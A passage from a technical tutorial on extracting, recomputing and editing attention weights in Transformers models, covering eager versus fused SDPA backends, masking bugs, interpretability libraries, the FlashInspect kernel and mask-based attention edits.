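The pull request also corrected the same masking logic in Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo, where it had been copied, and in the newly added JetMoe. It added tests that compare the outputs of SDPA and eager attention when output_attentions is on.

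A model loaded with `attn_implementation="eager"` avoided the problem, because the mask code was then set from the start to build a mask. This is a good reason to choose the backend when loading the model, even in old versions that still have the fallback.

The error is easy to detect in a causal model. The part of the pattern above the diagonal should be exactly zero, so for a prompt without padding one can add:

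```python
assert A[0].triu(1).abs().max() == 0
```

A check that each row sums to 1 would have passed, since the softmax normalises whatever scores it gets.

If eager attention and SDPA disagree by more than rounding can explain, either one may be at fault. In Llama 4, the bug was in the SDPA path. Hugging Face's *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* explains that the code converted a floating-point mask to True and False. The large negative numbers that marked hidden tokens became True, and the zeros became False. In SDPA, True means a token can be attended to, so the conversion inverted the mask. The developer who fixed it suspected that nobody had tested the SDPA version thoroughly.

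### Missing patterns in CLIP

The second bug affected CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After the move to version 5, users who asked its image model for attention patterns got None.

Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*, the message for pull request 43657, traces the missing attentions to two outer classes, CLIPVisionTransformer and CLIPTextTransformer. Each called an encoder and then built its own return value without the encoder's hidden states and attentions. The fix added the missing fields. Switching to eager attention, the usual advice when attentions are None, would not have helped because the backend was not the cause.

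The refactoring for version 5 caused similar trouble with hidden states. In a discussion with yukiu00 (2026), another developer found that CLIP's encoder had lost its explicit output_hidden_states argument. The library still accepted the option but ignored it, which yukiu00 reported as a regression. Cyrilvallez's rewrite of the collection code also needed a special case for CLIP, because other models use CLIP's inner transformer directly and bypass the public class that wraps it.

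To find out which kind of failure has occurred, one can put a hook on an attention module and look at its second output:

```python
seen = []
attn = model.model.layers[12].self_attn
handle = attn.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: seen.append(output[1]))
```

If `seen` contains a tensor after a forward pass, the layer computed the attention pattern but an outer class did not return it. If it contains None, the layer used a fused kernel. The module path is for Llama, and other models use different names for the same parts. `handle.remove()` removes the hook.

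### How NNsight, nnterp and TransformerBridge reach the pattern

Many researchers use a library for this instead of writing their own hooks. All three libraries below rely on eager attention to get the pattern, but they differ in where they read it and how much of the original model code they keep.

NNsight leaves the Hugging Face model as it is and adds a feature called `source`, which gives access to variables inside a forward method. It rewrites the method's code so that the user can intercept each function call. Each call is named after its function, plus a counter, as in `attention_interface_0`. The user can intercept calls inside the attention function in the same way, and can therefore read the attention scores, which an ordinary hook can't read, as the input to the softmax call.

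nnterp, a library built on NNsight, gives the same values one name across many models. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes the option, which is off by default:

```python
model = StandardizedTransformer(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", enable_attention_probs=True)
with model.trace(prompt):
    P = model.attention_probabilities[12].save()
```

For each supported architecture, nnterp stores the location of the pattern in the source code, usually just after dropout. The stored location can stop working if Hugging Face renames a variable or moves a call. That risk has probably grown, since Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0* announced a move from minor releases every five weeks to weekly ones. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 on 29 October 2026. For repairs, nnterp's *Advanced Features* documents `print_source()`, which prints the code around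 the point where the library reads the pattern.

nnterp also runs tests each time it loads a model. They check that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions change the output and that skipping a layer behaves as it should. Dumas reports that such tests caught a change in Transformers 4.54 on the day it came out. Qwen and Llama layers had begun to return a tensor instead of a tuple. Code that took `output[0]` to get the hidden states of the whole batch now got those of the first prompt only, with no error.

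Dumas calls the tests sanity checks, not proof that the values are right. The row-sum test checks whether nnterp has found a normalised pattern, so it would fail if nnterp had picked up the scores by mistake. It can't detect a missing causal mask, as the Llama bug shows.

Four model classes load in nnterp but had unfinished support for attention patterns as of the November 2025 paper: DbrxForCausalLM, GptOssForCausalLM, Qwen2MoeForCausalLM and StableLmForCausalLM. The row-sum test may be an obstacle for GptOss because its softmax includes a sink term that the code then drops, so a correct row sums to less than 1.

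TransformerBridge is the main interface of TransformerLens 3. Earlier versions of TransformerLens reimplemented every model, and TransformerLens now describes any divergence from the Hugging Face code as a latent source of bugs. The bridge wraps the Hugging Face model instead:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt)
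P = cache["blocks.12.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

In the TransformerLens source code, the bridge forces eager attention on the models it loads so that hooks can capture the attention scores and patterns. The user doesn't need to set an option for this. The loading function also accepts a model the user has already loaded, and it is safer to load that model with eager attention too.

Two other defaults can confuse comparisons with plain Transformers. The bridge loads weights in 32 bits unless the user chooses another format. It also puts a beginning-of-sequence token before the prompt, even for models trained without one. For GPT-2, this adds an extra row and column to the attention pattern and shifts every position by one.

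Some models, including GPT-2, compute queries, keys and values in one joint multiplication. For these models, the bridge splits the joint weight matrix into three and computes attention itself, as the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) shows. It follows the same steps as the eager function above, with one hook on the scores after the mask is applied and another on the pattern after the softmax.

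For these layers, the bridge still uses a reimplementation that has to match the original. It copies some unusual settings, such as an option to compute scores in 32 bits and another that divides them by the layer number. The same page, a test report from 9 May 2026, shows that the tests covered 86% of the file but did not run the code for either option. Anyone studying a model that uses these settings should first compare its outputs with those of the Hugging Face version.

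### Always on, or only on request

TransformerBridge uses eager attention whether or not anyone reads a pattern, while nnterp uses it only if the user asks. Both choices are defensible.

With eager attention always on, a hook on the attention pattern works in every run. The user can't get `None` by forgetting an option, or collect head outputs with one kernel and patterns with another. Adding a hook also leaves the computation unchanged, unlike in the Llama bug. This is convenient for exploratory work on short prompts, where researchers don't know in advance what they will want to look at and the extra time and memory are usually tolerable.

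Eager attention is better switched on only when needed, because it uses more memory and slightly changes the model's outputs. Much interpretability work gains nothing from it, since that work reads only the residual stream or the head outputs, which are still available with a fused kernel. On long prompts, the score and pattern tensors can exhaust the GPU's memory. According to TransformerLens, the outputs of its bridge and a default Hugging Face model differ by about 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic, and it recommends loading both with eager attention for a fair comparison. This removes the discrepancy, but both then differ from the model that people normally run.

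There is often no single deployed computation to be faithful to, because the kernel can change with the GPU, the PyTorch release or the padding of a batch. This weakens the argument about fidelity. Using one backend throughout an experiment matters more. Researchers who read attention patterns can load the model with eager attention for all runs and check once, on a few prompts, that the default backend gives nearly the same predictions. There is little reason to switch backends for individual calls, as the old fallback did.

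### Eager attention is not eager execution

Eager attention is different from eager execution, in which PyTorch runs a model's operations one at a time, as Python reaches them. The alternatives to eager execution are to compile the model with `torch.compile` or to record its GPU operations once as a CUDA graph and replay them.

Eager execution and eager attention are independent settings. A model that Transformers loads with default settings normally runs in eager execution but still uses a fused kernel, because PyTorch treats the call to SDPA as one operation. Turning off compilation therefore doesn't make the attention pattern available. Despite its name, vLLM's `enforce_eager` option turns off compilation and CUDA graphs but keeps the fused attention kernel.

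Compiling a model that uses eager attention may merge the scaling, the mask and the softmax into one kernel, so the scores may no longer exist as a separate tensor. The attention pattern is still available if the compiled code has to return it. Cyrilvallez notes that output collection works under `torch.compile`, but only with a single thread, because the compiler can't trace the mechanism that keeps the threads separate.

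Transformers also compiles the model automatically during some kinds of text generation. In early 2025, the old fallback's warning message interfered with this compilation. gante (2025), in *automatic compilation fixes*, proposed not logging the message when output_attentions was on, but closed the proposal without merging it. For a first look at a model's internals, it is simplest to use eager attention with compilation off, so that each line of the attention function runs as written.

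## Recovering selected attention weights while keeping a fused kernel

Eager attention computes every weight in every layer, but a researcher often wants only a few. In a prompt of 16,384 tokens, one head's pattern has 268 million entries, while the row showing where the last token attends has only 16,384. It can be better to keep the fused kernel and either recompute the weights of interest from the queries and keys or modify the kernel to write them out.

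### A custom attention function

The Transformers library keeps its attention functions in a registry called AttentionInterface, where users can add their own and select them the same way as the built-in backends. According to Hugging Face, a custom function receives the module, queries, keys, values and mask, and must accept other keyword arguments because models pass different ones. It returns the head outputs and, optionally, the attention weights.

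In Llama, the queries and keys that reach this function already include the rotation, so it is a convenient place to recompute part of the pattern. The function below gets the head outputs from the library's SDPA wrapper, then computes the attention rows of chosen query tokens for all heads:

```python
import torch
from transformers.masking_utils import sdpa_mask
from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward
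from transformers import AttentionMaskInterface, AttentionInterface

def sdpa_with_rows(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                   rows=None, **kwargs):
    out, _ = sdpa_attention_forward(
        module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs)
    if rows is None:
        return out, None

    b, heads, n_q, width = query.shape
    kv_heads, n_k = key.shape[1], key.shape[2]
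    scale = kwargs.get("scaling") or width ** -0.5

    q = query[:, :, rows].float().reshape(b, kv_heads, -1, width)
    S = (q @ key.float().transpose(2, 3) * scale).view(b, heads, -1, n_k)

    if attention_mask is not None:
        S = S.masked_fill(~attention_mask[:, :, rows], float("-inf"))
    elif n_q > 1:
        future = torch.arange(n_k, device=S.device) > rows[:, None]
        S = S.masked_fill(future, float("-inf"))
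    return out, S.softmax(dim=-1)
```

The `reshape` groups the four query heads that share a key head, so one multiplication can pair them with it without copying the keys four times. The code converts queries and keys to 32 bits because fused kernels keep their scores in 32 bits. If the model passes no scale, the code uses one divided by the square root of the head width, which is SDPA's default according to PyTorch.

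The user then registers the function, together with a mask function of the same name, and runs the model:

```python
AttentionInterface.register("sdpa_with_rows", sdpa_with_rows)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("sdpa_with_rows", sdpa_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa_with_rows")

P = []
attn = model.model.layers[12].self_attn
handle = attn.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: P.append(output[1]))
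model(**inputs, rows=torch.tensor([40, 41], device=model.device))
```

Models that support the registry pass extra keyword arguments, including `rows`, from the call down to the attention function. Calls without `rows` run plain SDPA. The attention module returns the recomputed rows as its second output, where eager attention puts the full pattern, so an ordinary hook can read them. For a single prompt, `P[0]` has shape (1, 32, 2, n). The function recomputes rows in every layer, and a test on `module.layer_idx` would restrict it to one.

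Row numbers start at 0 in each pass. During generation with a cache, each pass after the first has only row 0. In a left-padded prompt, the rows for padding tokens are NaN, whereas eager attention gives them uniform weights.

Calling SDPA doesn't guarantee that a fused kernel runs. Some layers of Google's Gemma 4 have heads of width 512, and PyTorch's flash and memory-efficient kernels don't support shared key heads wider than 256. According to transformers' *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA*, SDPA switched to the math backend for those layers without a warning, wrote out the full score matrix and ran out of memory on long inputs. The fix repeats the key heads before the call. If a fused backend had been named with `sdpa_kernel`, PyTorch would have raised an error instead of switching.

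### When the mask is None

The second registration in the code above is easy to forget. If the new name has no mask function, Transformers doesn't build a mask and passes `attention_mask=None` to every layer. In a language model, this silently drops the causal mask and "the model starts to cheat", according to the transformers commit message *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, written by a developer who ran into the problem. Hugging Face's documentation now includes that developer's warning.

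Which parts of the mask are lost depends on the custom function. One that computes its own matrix products loses the causal mask, as happened in the 2024 Llama bug. The function above would keep it, because the SDPA wrapper sets the causal flag whenever it receives several query tokens and no mask. But it would still lose the padding and sliding-window masks, so the error would appear only in padded batches or in models that limit how far back a token can attend.

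The attention function may receive no mask even when `sdpa_mask` is registered. In the masking code from Hugging Face (2025), `sdpa_mask` returns None for an ordinary causal prompt without padding, so that SDPA can use its causal flag and the flash kernel. None can therefore mean either that the causal rule applies or that no mask was registered, and the attention function can't distinguish the two cases. The code above therefore hides later tokens itself when it gets no mask.

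To catch the missing registration, one can run a padded batch once with the custom function and once with the standard SDPA backend, and compare the model's predictions. Comparing the recomputed rows with the kernel's output can't reveal it, because both would omit the padding mask and therefore agree.

### Between the projections and the softmax

It may seem simpler to hook `q_proj` and `k_proj` and multiply the results. TransformerLens makes this tempting, because its bridge has hook points named `hook_q` and `hook_k`. As TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* documents, these are the outputs of the query and key projections. Several steps can still lie between them and the attention weights:

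| Step | What the layer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key normalisation | Divides each head's query and key by its root mean square and multiplies by learned weights | Qwen3 |
| Rotary encoding | Rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on position | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Scale | Multiplies the dot products by a constant, which may vary by layer | GPT-2, with an optional division by layer number |
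| Head sharing | Pairs several query heads with one key head | Llama-3.1-8B, four to one |
| Sliding window | Hides keys more than a fixed distance back | Mistral 7B v0.1, 4,096 tokens |
| Score capping | Replaces S with c · tanh(S / c) | Gemma 2, with c = 50 |
| Learned sink | Adds a learned term to the softmax denominator | gpt-oss, one number per head |

Leaving out any of these steps gives a wrong pattern that still looks normal. Capping has almost no effect on small scores but compresses large ones. With Gemma 2's cap, scores of 40 and 38 become 33.2 and 32.1, so the first key gets about 3 times the weight of the second instead of 7 times. A sink lowers every weight in the row. In the earlier example with scores 2, 1, 3 and 0, a sink of 3 reduces the first weight from 0.237 to 0.144, and the four weights sum to 0.61.

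Normalisation and rotation happen before the attention function, so a registered function receives queries and keys that are already normalised and rotated. The other steps happen inside the function or the kernel, so the recomputation has to repeat them. The code above handles the scale, the shared heads and the mask, which includes the window when the prompt is long enough for the window to matter. A window of 4,096 counts the query token itself, so token 10,000 can attend to tokens 5,905 to 10,000.

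Gemma 2 passes its logit cap, and gpt-oss its attention sinks, to the attention function as extra arguments. The SDPA wrapper accepts these arguments but ignores them, because SDPA has no parameter for either. A custom function for these models should therefore wrap a backend that implements the cap or sink, such as FlexAttention, and apply the same formula to the recomputed rows.

The recomputation has to match what the kernel did, even if the kernel did something unintended. For some time, GPT-2's attention module did not pass its scale to the attention function. *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention*, from transformers, explains that two configuration options therefore had no effect with those backends. In a model configured to divide scores by the layer number, the fused scores in the twelfth layer would have been 12 times too large. Recomputing the weights with the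 configured scale would have produced the intended attention pattern instead of the one the model used.

A good test for nearly all these mistakes is to multiply a recomputed row by the head's value vectors and check that the result equals that token's head output z, up to rounding. The fused kernel has already returned z, so the test needs only one small multiplication. A match doesn't strictly prove that the row is correct, because in a head 128 numbers wide, many different rows give the same z when there are more than 128 keys. But forgetting a rotation or cap is very unlikely to produce one of those rows.

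### A single weight from L

The function above computes whole rows because the softmax needs a denominator. If the log-sum-exp L is available, a single weight is exp(S − L), which requires only that weight's own score S. In the four-score example, the first key's weight is exp(2 − 3.440) = 0.237.

Having L saves little for one row, since a row of scores takes few dot products anyway. It saves far more for a column, such as the weights that each of 16,384 tokens gives to one particular token near the start of the prompt. Computing that column takes at most 16,384 dot products per head with L, but about 134 million without it, because every row then needs its own denominator computed.

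SDPA doesn't return L, but a custom function can call flash-attn instead and keep the L it returns. For an unpadded prompt, this gives the weights that head h puts on key token j:

```python
scale = kwargs["scaling"]
out, L, _ = flash_attn_func(
    query.transpose(1, 2), key.transpose(1, 2), value.transpose(1, 2),
    softmax_scale=scale, causal=True, return_attn_probs=True)

S = scale * torch.einsum(
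    "bnd,bd->bn", query[:, h].float(), key[:, h // 4, j].float())
column = torch.exp(S - L[:, h])
column[:, :j] = 0        # earlier tokens cannot attend to token j
```

The last line is necessary because L doesn't include hidden keys. The formula gives a meaningless number for them, which can even exceed 1.

Recovering weights from L is more sensitive to score errors than taking a softmax over a full row. A softmax cancels any constant error in the scores, but with exp(S − L), an error of 0.1 in S becomes an error of about 10% in the weight. Summing exp(S − L) over a few full rows is therefore a quick check before trusting single entries. Each sum is 1 only if the recomputed scores are consistent with the ones the kernel used, whereas a softmax sums to 1 even when the scores are badly wrong.

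### One block of weights for a robot arm

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, recompute attention weights to help a robot arm avoid collisions. The arm's controller is π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A safety filter should treat most objects in the scene as obstacles, but not the one the arm is about to pick up. The researchers identify that object from a single attention head. They logged all heads over four episodes and chose layer 12, head 3, because its attention weight on the target object was the highest.

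Turning off the fused kernel would have been too slow for real-time control. Instead, hooks save the inputs of the attention modules during the normal forward pass. Once the model has returned its movements, the filter:

1. projects the saved action tokens to queries and the saved image tokens to keys, for the chosen layer only;
2. applies the rotary encoding at each token's absolute position;
3. expands the shared key heads to match the query heads;
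4. computes the scaled dot products and a softmax.

This takes 0.8 milliseconds per query of the model, compared with 243 milliseconds for the model itself. Working from layer inputs requires no changes to the model's code, but the user has to reimplement every step from the projection onwards, including those already done for a registered attention function.

The recovered values differ from the model's attention weights because the softmax in step 4 covers only the image tokens of one camera, so they sum to 1 within that image however little the head attended to it. If the head gave 3% of its weight to a cup, 1% to a bowl and 1% to the rest of the image, the recovered values would be 60%, 20% and 20%. The objects are still ranked correctly, which is enough to choose a target in one frame. But the filter adds up several frames, and a frame in which the head gave the image little weight counts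 as much as any other. Normalizing the same block of scores with L from the kernel would give the true weights.

When obstacles moved, the arm hit something in about 27% of episodes on average, compared with 71% for a filter that fixed its one obstacle at the start. Much of that difference probably comes from tracking the objects, which the simpler filter doesn't do. A separate analysis of 80 episodes is more informative about the attention head. Early attention to the target object predicted task success with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For attention to the destination, which didn't matter yet at that stage, the AUC was 0.55.

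### Eager attention in some layers only

One compromise is to use eager attention in a few layers and a fused kernel in the rest. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for vision-language models that reason at length about an image. The method estimates how much each region of the image contributes to each reasoning step. For each head, it averages the text-to-image attention weights over the step and the region. A small linear model, trained on the measured effects of hiding regions, combines these averages into the estimate.

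They use standard attention for what they call the cross-modal layers and FlashAttention for text-only layers. It is unclear which layers are cross-modal, because all four of their models put image and text tokens in one sequence, and every layer normally processes both. They prioritize storing weights from layers 11 to 20, so those may be the layers that used standard attention. To save memory, they store weights in 16 bits and keep only the averages once a reasoning step is complete.

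The attribution took about 2 milliseconds per token with fused kernels and 4 with SDPA's math backend, compared with 150 for hiding regions and rerunning the model. The linear model seems important to the attribution's accuracy. On a score for how well an attribution predicts the effect of hiding regions, plain averaged attention weights reached 0.40 on Qwen3-VL, not far above the 0.31 for random guesses, while the linear model's trained combination reached 0.72.

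In Transformers, a registered function can choose the backend by layer:

```python
from transformers.models.llama.modeling_llama import eager_attention_forward
from transformers.masking_utils import eager_mask

def mixed(module, *args, **kwargs):
    f = (eager_attention_forward if module.layer_idx in LAYERS
         else sdpa_attention_forward)
    return f(module, *args, **kwargs)

AttentionInterface.register("mixed", mixed)
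AttentionMaskInterface.register("mixed", eager_mask)
```

With `sdpa_mask`, the eager layers would process an unpadded prompt without any mask, as in the Llama bug. `eager_mask` avoids this because it always returns a floating-point mask, which both attention functions accept. However, SDPA can't use its flash backend when it receives a mask tensor, so the remaining layers will normally run on the memory-efficient kernel, which is also fused.

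### Exporting large weights from inside the kernel

Recomputation works well if you already know which tokens or heads to look at. Finding the strongest connections anywhere in a long conversation would mean recomputing the whole attention pattern. The kernel already computes all those scores, so it would be more efficient to save the highest ones before the kernel discards the rest.

*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) recovers selected attention weights with a kernel called FlashInspect. ORIGAMI runs interpretability programs inside vLLM while it serves users. These programs can read values at eight kinds of location in a layer, and the forward pass already writes all of them to memory except the attention weights. (The paper calls these attention scores, although they are the values after the softmax.) When a program reads attention weights, ORIGAMI replaces FlashAttention with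 FlashInspect, which returns every weight above a chosen threshold τ.

The difficulty is that a weight's final value depends on keys the kernel hasn't read yet. FlashInspect deals with this in two stages. It runs the usual online softmax, with its running maximum m and running sum ℓ, and adds the steps below:

```
for each tile, after updating m and ℓ:
    keep (query, key, S) wherever exp(S − m) / ℓ ≥ τ

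after the last tile:
    L = m + log ℓ
    for each kept entry, compute p = exp(S − L)
    discard the entry if p < τ
```

The first stage tests a partial weight, the weight the key would have if the row ended with the current tile. It stores the score instead of the exponential because the exponential is relative to a maximum that may still change. A separate small kernel runs the second stage.

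With the scores 2, 1, 3 and 0, tiles of two keys and a threshold of 0.2, this gives:

| Score | Partial weight in its own tile | Kept at first? | Final weight | In the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | Yes | 0.237 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.269 | Yes | 0.087 | No |
| 3 | 0.644 | Yes | 0.644 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.032 | No | 0.032 | No |

The key with score 1 looks important while only the first tile is available, and the second stage removes it once L is known.

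### Why the first stage misses nothing

A key that fails the first test can't pass the second. Let Z be the sum of exp(S) over all keys read so far. The kernel stores it in two parts, as Z = exp(m) · ℓ, so the partial weight of a key with score S is

```
exp(S − m) / ℓ = exp(S) / Z
```

Each further tile adds positive terms to Z and leaves exp(S) unchanged, so the partial weight can only fall or stay the same. Any key whose final weight is at least τ therefore had a partial weight of at least τ in its own tile, and the kernel kept it. This holds for any tile order. Rounding could affect a weight extremely close to τ.

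Blum and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that ℓ only grows. This isn't true in general, because ℓ is relative to the running maximum. Suppose the first tile has four scores of 0, and the second has a 10 and three more 0s. After the first tile, m is 0 and ℓ is 4. After the second, m is 10 and ℓ has shrunk to about 1.0003, although Z has grown from 4 to about 22,000. The algorithm is still correct, because its test uses m and ℓ from the same moment.

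The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most 1/τ of them can be at or above a threshold τ, however long the prompt is. A threshold of 0.2 allows at most five entries per row, and a threshold of 0.01 allows at most 100. For 16,384 tokens and a threshold of 0.01, one head in one layer returns at most 1.6 million entries, compared with 268 million in the full attention matrix.

The temporary list from the first stage can be longer, because every tile can contribute up to 1/τ keys that look important at the time. Blum and colleagues give it room for 16 times as many entries as the final bound. If the list overflows, the kernel marks the request's output as incomplete instead of silently dropping entries, but they never saw an overflow.

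A short calculation suggests why overflow should be rare. Suppose a tile raises the sum from Z to Z′. Each key it contributes to the list accounts for at least τZ′ of that increase, so the tile contributes at most (1 − Z/Z′)/τ keys, which is never more than log(Z′/Z)/τ. Adding this up over all tiles after the first, the list for one row can hold at most

```
(1/τ) · (1 + log(Z_last / Z_first))
```

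entries. For this to exceed 16/τ, Z has to grow by a factor of more than e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, after the first tile. The growth also has to be spread over at least 16 tiles, since a single jump adds at most 1/τ entries. An adversarial prompt might manage it, so the flag is worth checking.

### What the export costs

Blum and colleagues tested FlashInspect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with inputs of 16,000 tokens and outputs of 2,000, on A100 GPUs. They compared it with recomputing the weights, and measured both against vLLM without any interpretability program:

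| | FlashInspect | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per generated token | +4.9% | +22.7% |
| Total throughput | −5.2% | −19.9% |

They summarise this as about 4.5 times less overhead, which fits the latency figures, but the ratio for throughput is closer to 3.8. The difference probably comes from memory traffic. During generation, recomputation has to load the cached keys a second time, whereas FlashInspect uses scores already on the chip.

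Recomputation can add much less than 20%. Park and colleagues needed one block from one head, and recomputing it added about 0.3% to the model's running time. The export is most useful when a server has to monitor long requests and nobody knows in advance where to look. In that setting, general research tools add substantial overhead even when they don't read attention. In the same paper, adding a steering vector in one layer raised the time per token by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, because both ran without CUDA graphs. ORIGAMI's programs run inside the graph, and the same change added 1.2%.

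The test measures speed and provides less evidence about whether a thresholded list is good enough for the programs that use it. One such program detects jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Blum and colleagues feed it the list from FlashInspect but do not evaluate analysis of specific token positions.

### What a thresholded list loses

A list of large weights suits heads that attend mostly to a few tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens gives each of them 0.002, so with a threshold of 0.01 its list is empty. Subtracting the total of the listed weights from 1 shows how much attention is missing from the list, but not which tokens received it. In the four-score example, the list contains 0.237 and 0.644, so 0.119 is missing.

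This also makes averages over a dataset unreliable if many weights fall near the threshold, because a missing entry could be anything from zero to just under τ. If a token's weight drops from 0.011 to 0.009 between two prompts, the token disappears from the list.

Thresholding affects entropy, a common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, even more. Suppose half of a row's weight lies below a threshold of 0.01 in a prompt of 16,384 tokens. That half could be on about 50 tokens or spread thinly over all of them, so its contribution to the entropy could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.2 (in natural logarithms), and there is no way to narrow that range from the listed weights.

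FlashInspect also computes L, so a user who has kept the queries and keys can recover any missing weight as exp(S − L). Blum and colleagues note that the kernel could also save the weights at chosen positions, regardless of their size, without structural changes.

A kernel could also compute the exact entropy of every row by keeping one more running total per query and head. Since log P = S − L, the entropy of a row is L minus the weighted average of its scores. To get that average, the kernel would accumulate exp(S − m) · S alongside ℓ, correct it the same way when the maximum rises, and divide it by ℓ at the end. For the four scores, the weighted average is 2.493, and the entropy is 3.440 − 2.493 = 0.947.

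## Editing attention patterns and taking gradients through them

A recomputed copy of an attention pattern lets a researcher read the pattern, but not replace it during the forward pass or differentiate through it. The model continues from the head outputs that the fused kernel has already returned, so setting a weight in the copy to zero changes nothing downstream. The model's prediction also has no gradient with respect to the copy, and `torch.autograd.grad` raises an error when called to compute one.

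Eager attention makes all three possible, but not all at the same point in the code. An ordinary hook that replaces the attention module's second output runs too late to edit the pattern, because the module has already multiplied the pattern by the values. Code that edits the pattern has to run between the softmax and that multiplication, as nnterp, TransformerBridge and custom attention functions can. Gradients are available from the second output, because the returned tensor is the one the module used in the multiplication.

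Many edits don't need the pattern at all, so the fused kernel can stay.

### Blocking chosen pairs with a mask

To stop one token from attending to another, it is enough to change the mask, which the kernel applies before the softmax. Transformers accepts a four-dimensional mask of shape (batch, 1, queries, keys) in place of the usual padding mask:

```python
ids = inputs["input_ids"]
n = ids.shape[1]
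mask = torch.full((n, n), float("-inf"),
                  dtype=model.dtype, device=model.device).triu(1)
mask[40, 12] = float("-inf")    # token 40 cannot attend to token 12
out = model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=mask[None, None])
```

According to Hugging Face, the library uses such a mask as is instead of building its own. The mask must therefore include any padding and the causal rule, which `triu(1)` supplies here.

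In a floating-point mask, 0 keeps a query-key pair and minus infinity removes it. Padding masks use 1 for keep and 0 for hide, but in a floating-point mask those values would only add a small bias to the attention scores. A boolean mask has the same problem under eager attention. The library's `flash_attention_2` and `flex_attention` options use their own mask formats and don't accept a four-dimensional mask.

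The head axis has size 1, so all heads share the mask, and the model passes it to every layer. For a narrower edit, a hook can replace the mask just before one attention module runs. SDPA accepts any mask that broadcasts to the shape of the scores, so this mask can differ by head:

```python
causal = torch.full((n, n), float("-inf"),
                    dtype=model.dtype, device=model.device).triu(1)
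per_head = causal.expand(1, 32, n, n).clone()
per_head[0, 5, 40, 12] = float("-inf")    # head 5 only

attn = model.model.layers[12].self_attn
handle = attn.register_forward_pre_hook(
    lambda module, args, kwargs: (args, {**kwargs, "attention_mask": per_head}),
    with_kwargs=True)
```

The mask now has as many entries as the layer's attention pattern, which gives up much of the memory that the fused kernel saves.

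Blocking attention from token 40 to token 12 removes only the direct route between them. Token 20 may have copied information from token 12 in an earlier layer, and token 40 can still get it from token 20. An unchanged prediction is therefore weak evidence that token 12 was irrelevant.

### Adding a bias to scores

A floating-point mask can also hold ordinary numbers, which weaken or strengthen a connection without removing it. If a key has weight p and its score rises by b, its new weight is

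```
p · exp(b) / (1 − p + p · exp(b))
```

Subtracting 2 from the score of a key with weight 0.5 lowers the weight to 0.12.

FlexAttention does this without a large mask. Its `score_mod` argument is a function that receives a score and its batch, head, query and key indices, and returns a new score. PyTorch compiles the function into the kernel, so the bias can depend on the head or the distance between tokens without a tensor of n × n biases:

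```python
from torch.nn.attention.flex_attention import flex_attention
flex = torch.compile(flex_attention)

def weaken_first(score, b, h, q_idx, kv_idx):
    return torch.where((h == 5) & (kv_idx == 0), score - 2.0, score)

out = flex(query, key, value, score_mod=weaken_first,
           block_mask=block_mask, scale=scale, enable_gqa=True)
```

The `torch.compile` line is essential because without it, FlexAttention runs an unfused version that writes out the full score matrix. The causal rule goes in `block_mask`, FlexAttention's own mask format. In a Transformers model, the FlexAttention call belongs inside a registered custom attention function.

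### Zeroing a weight is not the same as masking a key

The documentation for nnterp has an example that edits the weights themselves. It sets all attention to the first token in one layer of GPT-2 to zero, then divides each row by its new sum. As printed, the example breaks in a causal model. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row becomes all zeros and the division gives NaN, which spreads to every token in the next layer. Leaving out the first row fixes this:

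```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    P = model.attention_probabilities[5]
    P[:, :, 1:, 0] = 0
    P /= P.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

The last step of the edit, renormalisation, matters a great deal. Suppose a row has weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value vectors are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30:

| Edit | Weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 17 |
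| First weight set to zero | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 12 |
| First weight set to zero, row renormalised | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 24 |
| First key masked | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 24 |

Masking a position gives the same result as zeroing its weight and renormalising, apart from rounding. The softmax divides the same exponentials by a smaller sum, so each remaining weight becomes P_j / (1 − P_1), where P_1 is the masked position's original weight. Zeroing without renormalising moves the output in the opposite direction.

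Zeroing the first token's attention weight without renormalizing the others measures what its value vector contributed. Masking the token shows what the head would do if that token weren't available, which includes the effect of larger weights on the other tokens. The two results differ most for the first token of a prompt, because many heads put most of their weight there when little else in the prompt is relevant to them. If that weight is 0.9, masking multiplies all the others by ten.

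*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced neurons in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. Most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-string token, probably because of this tendency, so the analysis excluded that token.

For a single key, both edits are possible with a fused kernel. With p as the recovered weight, v the key's value vector and z the head output:

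```
zeroed, not renormalised:   z − p v
masked:                     (z − p v) / (1 − p)
```

In the example, these give 17 − 5 = 12 and 12 / 0.5 = 24. A hook can write the result into the head's columns at the input of `o_proj`. The masked version loses precision when p is close to 1, so an actual mask is better in that case.

### Pasting in a pattern from another prompt

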